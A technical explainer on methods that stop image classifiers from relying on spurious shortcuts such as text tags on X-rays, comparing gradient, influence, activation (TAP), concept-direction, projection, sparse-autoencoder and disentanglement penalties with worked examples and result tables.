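A hospital may have no clean set of X-rays, but its staff may still be able to point to the text tag in the corner of each image. An annotator marks the pixels that should not matter, and a penalty during training discourages the network from using them. The marks form a *mask*, which is 1 at the pixels the network should ignore and 0 elsewhere. The mask only determines where the penalty applies, so the network still receives the whole image.

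### Penalising input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the penalty to input gradients. If the gradient is zero at every marked pixel, a small change to the tag has no effect on the output. For each image, the loss is:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ_d [ M_d × ∂/∂x_d ( Σ_k log p_k ) ]²

Here *x_d* is pixel *d*, *M_d* is the mask at that pixel and *p_k* is the probability of label *k*. The full version also includes a standard penalty on large weights.

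The logarithm is necessary because probabilities add up to 1. Without it, the sum over labels would be constant and its gradient would be zero. The logarithm also keeps the penalty effective when the network is confident. With two labels, the gradient of the summed logarithms is (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of the network's score, where *p* is the probability of the first label. At *p* = 0.99, that factor is −0.98. The gradient of the probability itself has a factor of *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.01, so penalizing it would have little effect on a confident network that uses the tag.

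Ross and colleagues could instead have rewarded large gradients at the relevant pixels, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They also chose not to delete the marked pixels, because a mask can be imprecise and cover something useful.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with the same kind of grey patch that Zhang and colleagues later used. A small fully connected network scored 55% when the patches were random, compared with 96% for one trained and tested on ordinary digits. With the patches masked, the penalty brought accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits.

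The penalty can work when only some of the training images have masks. Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny coloured images that it could classify by either of two rules. Providing masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set, made the network switch rules. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 were enough.

They recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size, which is useful because it doesn't require validation data without the shortcut. In their test, setting λ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy.

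### Why gradient penalties are slow

To reduce a penalty, training has to calculate how it changes with each of the network's weights *θ*. A gradient penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so this calculation needs a second derivative:

∂/∂θ (∂f/∂x)² = 2 × ∂f/∂x × ∂²f/∂θ∂x

Ordinary training makes one forward pass through the network to get the output and one backward pass to get the gradients. With this penalty, computing the loss also requires a backward pass. Training has to differentiate through that pass too, which takes more time and more memory for intermediate results.

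In a later paper, *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) argued that input gradients are computed for a fixed network and don't reflect how it learned from its data. They therefore used *influence functions*, which estimate how changing a training image would change the trained network. The exact calculation uses the inverse of a huge matrix of second derivatives, so they replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves the other terms unchanged. At each marked pixel, their penalty is the square of this simplified influence multiplied by the input gradient. The influence is already a second derivative, so training with the penalty requires third derivatives.

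They tested both penalties on VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, using photographs of horses and dogs in which a source tag correlates with the label. One test scrambled the marked area, so a network that ignores the tag should still do well. Accuracy was 71% without a penalty, 81% with the gradient penalty and 84% with the influence penalty. The other test scrambled everything except the marked area, so a network that ignores the tag should fall to about 50%. Accuracy was 74% without a penalty, 65% with the gradient penalty and 76% with the influence penalty. The network trained with the influence penalty could therefore still classify most photographs from the area it was supposed to ignore.

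The influence penalty did better on photographs of diseased leaves, where the background was the shortcut. It raised accuracy with a scrambled background from 50% to 62%, and lowered accuracy with a scrambled leaf from 70% to 51%. Shao and colleagues also report that the extra derivative added little training time. Training on the digits took nine minutes, compared with seven for the gradient penalty, but that network had only two small hidden layers.

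### From gradients to activations

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP) in November 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2024. TAP avoids these higher derivatives by penalizing activations, which the network already computes in its forward pass.

Each layer of a *convolutional network* moves small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. This produces one grid per filter, called a *channel*. The grids keep the layout of the image, so activations in the top-left corner of a grid mostly describe the top-left corner of the X-ray. A mask drawn on the image therefore corresponds to positions in any layer.

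TAP first adds up the channels at each position to make one *activation map* per layer:

A_ab = Σ_c ReLU(Z_cab)

*Z_cab* is the response of filter *c* at position (*a*, *b*). The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative response in one channel can't cancel a positive response in another.

The second step fits the mask to the layer. TAP enlarges the marked area by one pixel in every direction, because filters next to the tag also respond to it. It then shrinks the mask to the layer's grid size by averaging. Zhang and colleagues chose one pixel as a compromise, since a larger margin would suppress too much of the useful image.

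Finally, TAP multiplies each activation map by its mask, adds up the results and averages over the *L* layers:

penalty = (1/L) Σ_l Σ_ab M^l_ab × A^l_ab

Suppose an X-ray measures 224 × 224 pixels and has a tag 30 pixels wide and 10 high. Enlarging the mask makes it 32 × 12. In ResNet-18, the first penalised layer has a 56 × 56 grid, so each position corresponds to 4 × 4 pixels. If the mask lines up with the grid, it covers 24 positions completely. The last penalised layer has a 7 × 7 grid, where each position corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels. The same mask covers 37.5% of a single position, which gets a mask value of 0.375. The activation there depends on both the tag and the tissue around it, so the penalty suppresses information about both.

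In deep networks, Zhang and colleagues penalise only a few layers, spaced roughly evenly from early to late. In ResNet-18, they penalise the outputs of the four main blocks.

### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that penalising activations can also remove input gradients. If a layer's filters minimise all the activations that a pixel can affect, the layer's gradient with respect to that pixel is zero. This is because ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so once its input is below zero, a small change to the pixel does not change the output.

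The theorem does not guarantee that a trained network ignores the tag. Its proof minimises only the penalty, but training also minimises the classification loss, which the tag helps to reduce, so the result is a compromise that depends on λ. The theorem also requires a penalty on every activation that the pixel can affect. In the last layers of a deep network, that can be the whole grid, but TAP's mask extends only one pixel beyond the tag, so activations outside the mask could still carry information about it. Finally, the proof covers a plain sequence of convolutional layers, whereas ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 also have connections that skip layers.

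Even a gradient of zero would only rule out an effect from small changes. For example, a unit might output 0 for tags with a brightness below 0.4 and 1 for tags above 0.6, with a steep rise in between. If every training tag has a brightness of 0 or 1, the gradient is zero on every training image, but swapping a dark tag for a bright one still changes the output from 0 to 1. A gradient penalty would be zero for this unit, while TAP would penalise its output of 1 for bright tags. In this respect, penalising activations is a stronger constraint than the theorem suggests.

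A network could still weaken TAP by scaling down its activations. If the unit's output shrinks from 1 to 0.001 and the next layer multiplies it by 1,000, the penalty becomes a thousand times smaller and the prediction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues train with weight decay, which makes this harder by discouraging large weights, but the theorem doesn't rule out this rescaling.

### The two-feature example with a penalty

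The earlier toy example, in which *c* agrees with the label *y* 90% of the time and *s* always does, shows how strong a penalty has to be. We now replace the log-loss with squared error, which gives a simple exact solution, and penalise only the shortcut's weight:

loss = average of (y − w_c·c − w_s·s)² + λ·w_s²

In this model, the gradient of the score with respect to *s* is *w_s*, so this penalty is a gradient penalty with *s* masked. It is also a penalty on the activation *w_s·s*, the shortcut's contribution to the score, because the square of that activation is *w_s*².

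The average of *c·y* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and so is the average of *c·s*. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations:

w_c + 0.8·w_s = 0.8

0.8·w_c + (1 + λ)·w_s = 1

The solution is:

w_s = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ)

w_c = 0.8 × (1 − w_s)

Without a penalty, the shortcut's weight *w_s* is 1 and the core feature's weight *w_c* is 0. As λ grows, *w_s* shrinks and *w_c* rises to replace it. When the two features conflict, the model predicts according to *c* if *w_c* exceeds *w_s*, which happens when λ is above 0.45.

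An equal penalty on both weights never achieves this, because the ratio *w_c*/*w_s* is then 0.8λ/(λ + 0.36), which stays below 0.8 however large λ is. The table compares the two penalties.

| λ | *w_s* and *w_c*, penalty on *s* only | Accuracy once *s* is random | *w_s* and *w_c*, equal penalty | Accuracy once *s* is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 50% | 1.00 and 0.00 | 50% |
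| 0.1 | 0.78 and 0.17 | 50% | 0.81 and 0.14 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.26 and 0.59 | 90% | 0.40 and 0.24 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.03 and 0.77 | 90% | 0.09 and 0.07 | 50% |

The equal penalty mostly makes the model less confident. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* (Hong et al., 2025) shows that real methods can similarly suppress causal features along with the spurious ones.

Most real masks would fall somewhere between these two cases, because they also cover a little of the core feature. If the penalty affects *w_c* with a fraction *r* of its full strength, the core feature dominates only when:

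λ > 0.36 / (0.8 − r)

With a perfect mask, *r* is 0 and the threshold is 0.45. An imprecise mask can need a stronger penalty. The threshold rises to 1.2 at *r* = 0.5, and no penalty is strong enough once *r* reaches 0.8.

The penalty also succeeds where matching a teacher's outputs failed, because the mask identifies where the shortcut is, which the labels and the teacher's outputs do not. If *c* and *s* never conflict in the training data, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly. Any positive penalty on *w_s* then makes *w_s* = 0 and *w_c* = 1 the best solution.

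TAP adds up the activations without squaring them. In this example, that replaces λ·*w_s*² with λ·|*w_s*|, and the solution becomes *w_s* = 1 − λ/0.72. The shortcut's weight then reaches exactly zero at λ = 0.72, while the squared penalty shrinks it but never reaches zero.

### Tests on chest and knee X-rays

Zhang and colleagues compared the three penalties on the chest X-rays with text tags described earlier and on 8,260 knee X-rays that doctors had graded for arthritis on a five-step scale. Each grade had its own tag in the knee images, but the team assigned these tags at random for the permuted test. The chest score is the F-score, where higher is better, and the knee score is the average error in grades, where lower is better. Each figure in the table is the average score on the permuted images over five training runs.

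| Training | Chest, DenseNet-121 | Chest, ResNet-18 | Chest, VGG-16 | Knee, DenseNet-121 | Knee, ResNet-18 | Knee, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.490 |
| No penalty | 0.426 | 0.711 | 0.717 | 1.650 | 1.641 | 1.587 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.429 | 0.891 | 0.928 | 1.233 | 1.224 | 1.167 |
| Influence penalty | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.825 | 1.322 | 1.304 | 1.422 |
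| TAP | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.587 |

TAP matched the networks trained on clean data on all three chest tests and came close on two of the three knee tests. The older penalties worked for only some networks on the chest X-rays and did badly with every network on the knees. With the gradient penalty, VGG-16's error on the knees was only 0.275 when the tags were as in training, so the network was still using them. DenseNet-121, also trained with the gradient penalty, had an error of 1.179 even on those images, so it had barely learned to grade knees.

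The weakest result for TAP with text tags is VGG-16 on the knees. The network's error rose from 0.399 with familiar tags to 0.587 with random ones, so it still relied on the tags somewhat. The runs also varied widely.

Replacing the tags with a bright or dark stripe near the edge made the knee task harder. TAP's errors on the permuted images were 0.687 to 0.845, depending on the network, compared with 0.505 to 0.630 for networks trained on clean data. The other two penalties gave errors above 1.06. On the chest X-rays with stripes, TAP stayed within 0.015 of the networks trained on clean data.

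On the digits with grey patches, where the network had only two convolutional layers, TAP was slightly worse than the older methods. It scored 97.9% on permuted images, compared with 98.7% for the gradient penalty and 98.2% for the influence penalty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because shallow networks have a larger share of their weights in fully connected layers, which TAP doesn't penalise.

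These results depend on almost ideal conditions. Zhang and colleagues call the masks ground-truth annotations and treat them as a stand-in for a human teacher, but nobody drew them by hand. Scripts in their released code, *Training with Targeted Activation Penalties (TAPs)*, add the tags and stripes, so the shortcut's exact location is known. The researchers also used the permuted validation images described earlier to choose λ. The results are strong evidence that TAP can work with an accurate mask and a well-chosen λ, but hand-drawn masks would probably contain errors.

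### Speed and memory

The next table gives the number of training steps per second, with memory in gigabytes in brackets, for batches of 16 X-rays.

| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.1 (4.4) | 38.5 (2.5) | 11.6 (4.4) |
| Gradient penalty | 2.6 (9.7) | 12.5 (3.2) | 3.0 (9.2) |
| Influence penalty | 1.7 (8.6) | 7.3 (4.0) | ran out of memory |
| TAP | 11.8 (4.4) | 36.7 (2.5) | 12.0 (4.5) |

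TAP adds almost no time or memory to ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues report that it needs about a quarter of the training time and half the memory of the older penalties. That is accurate for VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, but with ResNet-18 TAP needed about a third of the gradient penalty's time and 78% of its memory.

The difference matters most when choosing λ, because testing each value requires a new training run. For EfficientNet-B0, which has 237 layers, tuning on the knee X-rays took 4 hours of GPU time for TAP, 50 for the gradient penalty and 140 for the influence penalty.

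### A shortcut can leave the gradients and stay in the activations

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tags inside the trained networks. For each X-ray, they found the quarter of the image with the largest input gradients, and did the same for the activations at four depths. They measured the fraction of the tag that fell within each of these quarters. A tag that the network processed like a random patch would score about 0.25. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on the knee X-rays, with the error on permuted images in the last column.

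| Training | Input gradients | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Permuted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.490 |
| No penalty | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.587 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.167 |
| Influence penalty | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.422 |
| TAP | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.587 |

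The gradient penalty almost removed the tag from the input gradients, as its formula requires, so a heatmap based on them would have looked as good as one from the network trained on clean data. But the tag remained among the strongest activations in the last of the four layers, and the network still made large errors when the tags changed.

The network trained on clean data also responded strongly to the tag in its first three layers, probably because letters have sharp edges and early layers respond to edges. A strong response in those layers is therefore not a problem by itself. The clean network's response was gone by layer 4, so the last layer separates networks that rely on the tag from those that don't much better than earlier layers do.

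TAP doesn't always clear the earlier layers either. In DenseNet-121 on the same X-rays, 99% of the tag was still in the top quarter at the third penalised layer, but none of it was at the fourth layer. The permuted error was 0.623, close to the 0.600 of the network trained on clean data, so removing the tag late was enough in this case.

A network can rely on a shortcut even when its input gradients there are low, and this can happen without a gradient penalty. In the untreated DenseNet-121 on the chest X-rays, only 8% of the tag was among the largest gradients, well below chance, but the network did far worse when the tags were swapped.

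### Later tests, and transformers

A test from November 2026 also found that explanations can improve more than behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and tied a coloured patch, the background or an overall colour tint to the label. The shortcut's prevalence was 50%, 80% or 95%. They trained a ResNet-18 and a *vision transformer*, a network that divides an image into tiles and passes information between all of them.

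Their masks marked the item of clothing. One method penalised the share of the input gradients that fell outside the item, and another rewarded gradients that matched the mask. These two methods raised the share of the explanation that fell on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Adding copies of the training images with everything but the item removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gains came mainly with patches and backgrounds, which are easy to separate from the item.

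Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test TAP, so their results don't show that activation penalties have the same weakness. But the results do raise the question of whether someone with an accurate mask should simply cover the shortcut. Ross and colleagues objected that masks are imprecise and that covering pixels requires deciding what to replace them with. Zhang and colleagues had exact masks but didn't compare TAP with a network trained on covered images, so it's unclear how much TAP improves on covering the shortcut.

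Zhang and colleagues planned to extend TAP beyond convolutional networks, but no version for transformers appears to have been published by December 2026. TAP is hard to extend to transformers because it relies on each activation describing a known part of the image. In a transformer, information about a tag can move to any other patch within a single layer, so suppressing the activations at the tag's position may not remove that information.

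Related methods for transformers apply the mask to a map of relevance or attention instead. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as a bird's beak and wings, and an image model finds them, so nobody has to draw masks. Training then raises the relevance *Φ* at the positions inside these parts and lowers it elsewhere:

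loss outside the parts = −average of log(1 − *Φ*)

A further loss term keeps the network's original predictions from changing too much. Training used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard networks get them wrong, one transformer's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 24.1%. It reached only 19.1% without the loss that lowers relevance outside the parts, but still reached 24.1% without the loss that raises relevance inside them, so the penalty on relevance outside the parts accounted for most of the gain.

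Elisha and colleagues also adapted two older gradient-based methods for comparison, one of them from Ross and colleagues. On artificial images that vary an object's position, rotation and size, these two methods raised the same transformer's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.6 points, while the relevance method raised it by 4.9 to 11.9. None of these tests includes a planted shortcut, so they measure robustness to unfamiliar images rather than reliance on a particular feature.

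Automatic masks also make the choice of legitimate features depend on the model that proposes the masks. Elisha and colleagues see it as an advantage that their masks can include helpful context, such as water for recognising ducks, but water is the shortcut on Waterbirds.

*CAMAL* (2026) uses segmentation masks to increase attention to relevant regions and suppress it in spurious ones. It also extracts the attention maps for a whole batch at once, so the computational overhead of extraction no longer grows with the number of images.

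### Where masks stop working

TAP needs a mask for each image, because a tag can be in a different corner every time. For the two medical datasets, that would mean marking more than 13,000 X-rays by hand. A teacher trained on clean images can generate the masks instead, though less accurately.

The shortcut also has to occupy a limited area. A colour tint, a scanner's noise or a difference in image sharpness affects every pixel, so an accurate mask would cover the entire image. TAP would then penalise the core feature's activations as well, much like the equal penalty in the two-feature example, which failed at every strength. A similar problem arises when the shortcut overlaps the core feature, as when a chest drain crosses the collapsed part of a lung. Penalties on a direction in activation space do not need a location, but they require another way to identify the shortcut.

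## How can a penalty target a shortcut that has no fixed location?

A mask cannot isolate a shortcut such as scanner noise or a turn of phrase, but people can often still label which examples contain it. Researchers can then use those labels to look for the shortcut in the network's activations, where it may have its own direction even if it overlaps everything else in the input.

### Estimating a direction from examples

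We can treat an image's activations at any layer as the coordinates of a point. If noisy images tend to lie to one side of clean ones, the step from the clean images to the noisy ones is the concept direction for noise, also called a concept activation vector.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, estimate this direction from images of a single class, some with the shortcut and some without. They record each filter's strongest response in the last convolutional layer and calculate how these responses vary with the shortcut:

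h = Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄)

Here *a* is an image's list of activations, *t* is 1 if the image contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't, and the bars mark averages. An activation that tends to be higher when the shortcut is present gets a positive entry in *h*, and one unrelated to the shortcut gets an entry near zero.

An older approach trains a linear classifier to detect the shortcut and uses its weights as the direction, but those weights can point the wrong way. Suppose one unit responds to both the shortcut and image contrast, and a second responds only to contrast. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel out the contrast, which gives the direction (1, −1). Adding the shortcut to an image changes only the first unit, so the true direction is (1, 0), which the covariance formula finds.

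Dreyer and colleagues checked this by adding shortcuts to images and measuring how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the average change had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the covariance direction and below 0.6 with the directions from classifiers (1 means a perfect match).

Using a single class matters just as much. If we pool both classes in the earlier toy example, the core feature *c* rises and falls with the shortcut *s*, and the estimated direction for (*c*, *s*) is (0.8, 1) instead of (0, 1). A strong penalty along it forces the weights to satisfy:

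0.8·w_c + w_s = 0

Any score that meets this condition has zero covariance with the label, so the best remaining model gives every example a score of zero. The penalty has removed the core feature along with the shortcut.

Within one class the label is fixed, so *c* no longer varies with *s* and the estimate is correct. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that this requires a class containing images both with and without the shortcut. If every sick patient's scan is noisy and every healthy patient's is clean, the training data contain no such class, and someone has to find or make a few counterexamples.

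### Penalising sensitivity along the direction

Dreyer and colleagues then fine-tune the network with an extra loss term:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (∇_a f · h)²

The dot product of *h* and ∇_a *f*, the score's gradient with respect to the chosen layer's activations, measures how the score changes when the activations move slightly in the shortcut's direction. In the toy example, using the correct direction (0, 1) gives the penalty λ·*w_s*², which is the targeted penalty that worked in the previous section.

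The chosen layer and all earlier ones must stay frozen during fine-tuning. Otherwise, they could learn to represent the shortcut along a different direction, which the penalty would miss. Freezing them also saves time, because the extra gradient only has to pass through the later layers. On VGG-16, the method added about 20% to training time, compared with 73% for the penalty on input gradients.

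Two of the tests used shortcuts that cover the whole image. In X-rays of children's hands, from which the network estimates age, the team brightened some images from one age group. In photographs of skin lesions, they hid a text message almost invisibly in the last two or three bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images. The table shows per cent accuracy on test images that all have the shortcut, with accuracy on clean images in brackets. The projection method, explained below, deletes the direction instead of penalising it.

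| Images and network | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | Projection | Penalty along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, VGG-16 | 49.8 (78.8) | 49.8 (78.8) | 77.4 (78.9) | 77.7 (78.8) |
| Hands, ResNet-18 | 46.3 (75.1) | 47.9 (74.5) | 70.7 (75.0) | 74.2 (71.1) |
| Hands, EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3 (78.2) | 49.6 (78.4) | 35.1 (65.2) | 70.3 (77.6) |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 34.9 (76.2) | 42.8 (76.7) | 49.0 (75.1) | 57.0 (74.3) |
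| Skin, ResNet-18 | 56.8 (81.8) | 61.1 (78.7) | 59.9 (60.8) | 71.2 (78.5) |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 62.9 (84.2) | 68.7 (83.1) | 29.6 (19.7) | 75.6 (78.7) |

The input-gradient penalty barely helped on the hand images because its mask had to cover the entire image. The penalty along the direction gave the best accuracy on images with the shortcut in all six cases. On skin lesions, however, it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points, and VGG-16 was still 17 points less accurate with the hidden message than without it.

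The penalty also needs tuning for each network. On the hand X-rays, the best λ was 100 million for VGG-16 and 500 billion for EfficientNet-B0. Dreyer and colleagues always applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer and left open how to choose the best layer.

### Removing the direction instead

Projection needs no λ. If *v* is the shortcut's direction, scaled to length 1, and *z* is the average activation of images without the shortcut, each image's activations become:

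a′ = a − [(a − z)·v] v

Every image now has the same value along *v*, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell images apart. The method can work without further training, and any later fine-tuning should change only the layers after the projection.

Training with a penalty balances suppressing the shortcut against accuracy on the training labels, while a projection deletes everything along *v*, including any part of the core feature that lies there. The projection may have deleted part of the core feature in EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions, where accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2% to 19.7%.

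Projection also affects every class. When Dreyer and colleagues paired a timestamp with photographs of tench, a fish, projection lowered VGG-16's accuracy on related classes such as digital clocks, which the network recognises partly by similar features. The penalty can apply to the tench score alone, and when it did, accuracy on the related classes did not fall. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) makes projection more selective by applying it only under conditions that depend on the class and the artefact.

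Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025, deletes unwanted directions during fine-tuning. The toy example shows why this can prevent a model from learning a shortcut. If we set *s* to zero throughout training, changing *w_s* has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its initial value. With squared error, *w_c* rises to 0.8. If *w_s* started at zero, the model still ignores the shortcut when we stop setting *s* to zero after training.

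If the model already relied on the shortcut, with *w_s* = 1, its score without the projection is 0.8·*c* + *s*, and it follows *s* whenever *c* and *s* conflict. Applying the projection during fine-tuning can therefore stop a model from learning a new shortcut, but an old one may return unless the projection stays in place.

### When directions overlap

Features that often occur together tend to have similar estimated directions. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such directions entangled and notes that a measurement of a network's sensitivity to one concept then includes its sensitivity to the others.

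Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, reduce the overlap by estimating many directions at once. If the rows of a matrix *C* are the directions, each of length 1, the entries of *CCᵀ* are their cosine similarities. The team adds a penalty on the difference between this matrix and the identity matrix *I*:

loss = estimation loss + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The penalty is zero when all the directions are perpendicular to each other. If α is too large, the directions become perpendicular but no longer match their concepts.

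To test the method, the team added a timestamp to 40% of the blond people in CelebA and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Projecting along the ordinary timestamp direction helped only slightly on images with timestamps and greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. With the adjusted direction, the network did well on both. The adjustment used labels for the box, the timestamp and 40 facial attributes, so it can separate the shortcut only from concepts that someone has labelled.

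### Muting the units of a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* can separate overlapping features without a label for each one. It is a small network that turns a list of activations into a longer list, with most entries close to zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from the longer list. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in the longer list. Each entry, or unit, often responds to a more specific feature than the original activations do.

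Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* at the ESANN conference in April 2026. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before a classifier's final layer, then calculate each unit's correlation with the presence of the shortcut in a few labelled images. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the activations and pass them to the final layer, without retraining the classifier.

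The labelled images must not repeat the correlation in the training data. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so in a random sample the units that respond to birds would also correlate with the background. Ahsan and colleagues therefore label equal numbers of images from all four groups, or from the two groups that share a label. The two-group version needs as few as 50 images, such as 25 benign skin lesions with a coloured bandage and 25 without.

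The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The comparison method retrains the classifier's last layer on 25 images from each of the four groups.

| Images and network | Untreated | Muting units, 50 labelled images | Retraining the last layer, 100 labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.3 | 20.6 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 81.8 | 78.4 |
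| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 45.6 | 58.4 |

Muting units worked especially well for ResNet50 on skin lesions, where it also raised average accuracy across groups from 71.6% to 82.1%. If the muted units had carried much of the core feature, the average would probably have fallen.

AlexNet improved less. More labels greatly improved retraining but hardly improved muting. With 200 labelled images per group, retraining AlexNet's last layer gave 66.1% on skin lesions, against 58.9% for muting units. Muting therefore seems most useful when labels are scarce and the autoencoder encodes the shortcut in separate units.

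### Giving the disease and the confounder separate activations

Another approach trains the network from the start to keep the two kinds of information apart. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. Their network reduces each image to four activations. Two of them, *z₁*, predict the disease, and the other two, *z₂*, predict the *confounder*, their term for the shortcut. The loss is:

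loss = average cross-entropy for the two predictions + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

*D* measures how strongly *z₁* and *z₂* depend on each other. If *z₁* contains no information about the confounder, the disease prediction cannot use the confounder.

One measure, distance correlation, checks whether images that are far apart in *z₁* also tend to be far apart in *z₂*. Another uses an extra neural network to estimate mutual information, which is how much *z₁* reveals about *z₂*. A third, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the distributions of *z₁* and *z₂*. Müller and Berens also tried *rebalancing*, which shows the network rare combinations of disease and confounder more often.

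In one task, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex. In another, the disease was drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the confounder was a filter that altered the texture of the whole image. Disease and confounder matched in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUC on test images with this correlation reversed, and how accurately a simple classifier could recover the confounder from *z₁* (guessing would give 50%).

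| Training | Lungs, AUC | Sex recovered from *z₁* | Retina, AUC | Filter recovered from *z₁* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| MMD | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% |
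| MMD and rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

Distance correlation alone barely helped on the lung images. One likely reason is that the penalty conflicts with the correct solution. When disease and sex match in 95% of the images, their labels have a correlation of 0.9. Activations that predict both labels perfectly must therefore depend on each other, which the penalty discourages. Rebalancing removes the correlation and therefore the conflict. The same conflict applies to mutual information, which worked without rebalancing, so this can't be the whole explanation. Training with mutual information took 52 minutes on the lung images, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

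Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the activations are distributed. A more basic weakness is that their formula is lowest when *z₁* and *z₂* have the same distribution. An exact copy of *z₂* meets that condition, so the penalty can be at its minimum while *z₁* contains everything about the confounder.

Separating the activations added little accuracy on the lungs, where rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best methods, but it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 on the retina. Rebalancing needs at least a few images that go against the correlation. At 100% prevalence there are none, and *z₁* and *z₂* can't be independent if they both predict their labels.

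### The objection that penalties suppress core features

Hong et al. argue that penalties meant to remove shortcuts often weaken core features too. They divide the inputs to a linear model into three groups. *C* contains core features that an expert has named, such as a bird's beak, *U* contains core features that nobody has named, and *S* contains the shortcuts. A pre-trained network supplies *U* and *S* mixed together, so an ordinary penalty has to penalize them alike, and it usually does not penalize *C*.

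An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Suppose *U* and *S* are identical in the training data and need a combined weight of 2. If neither weight is negative, the L1 penalty is 2 however the model divides the total, so the model can put all the weight on the shortcut. The L2 penalty is lowest when each weight is 1, which leaves the model relying equally on the core feature and the shortcut.

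Hong et al. also state that an L2 penalty never increases a shortcut's weight. But they prove only that certain combinations of weights shrink. A single weight can still grow, which makes their objection stronger. Suppose we swap the roles in the toy example, so that the perfect predictor is the core feature and the 90% predictor is the shortcut. The shortcut's weight is then 0 without a penalty and 0.24 with an equal L2 penalty at λ = 1.

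Their second result gives conditions under which a penalty removes the shortcut completely. It assumes one feature of each kind, with the shortcut a mixture of the other two:

S = δ_c·C + δ_u·U

Let all the weights and both δs be positive. If the model gives *S* a weight of *t*, it can lower the weight on *C* by δ_c·*t* and the weight on *U* by δ_u·*t* without changing any prediction. When an L1 penalty covers all three weights, as in this proof, its total changes by:

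t × (1 − δ_c − δ_u)

If δ_c + δ_u is below 1, using the shortcut raises the penalty, so the model drops it. If the sum is above 1, shifting weight from both core features to the shortcut lowers the penalty. With an equal L2 penalty, the model always gives the shortcut some weight, because slightly reducing two large weights lowers the penalty more than adding one tiny weight raises it.

Hong et al. recommend rescaling all features to the same variance so that δ_c + δ_u equals 1, but rescaling does not generally ensure this. If *C* and *U* are independent and all three features have a variance of 1, the squares of the δs add up to 1 instead. An equal mixture then has δs of about 0.71, which sum to about 1.41, so the L1 penalty still favours the shortcut.

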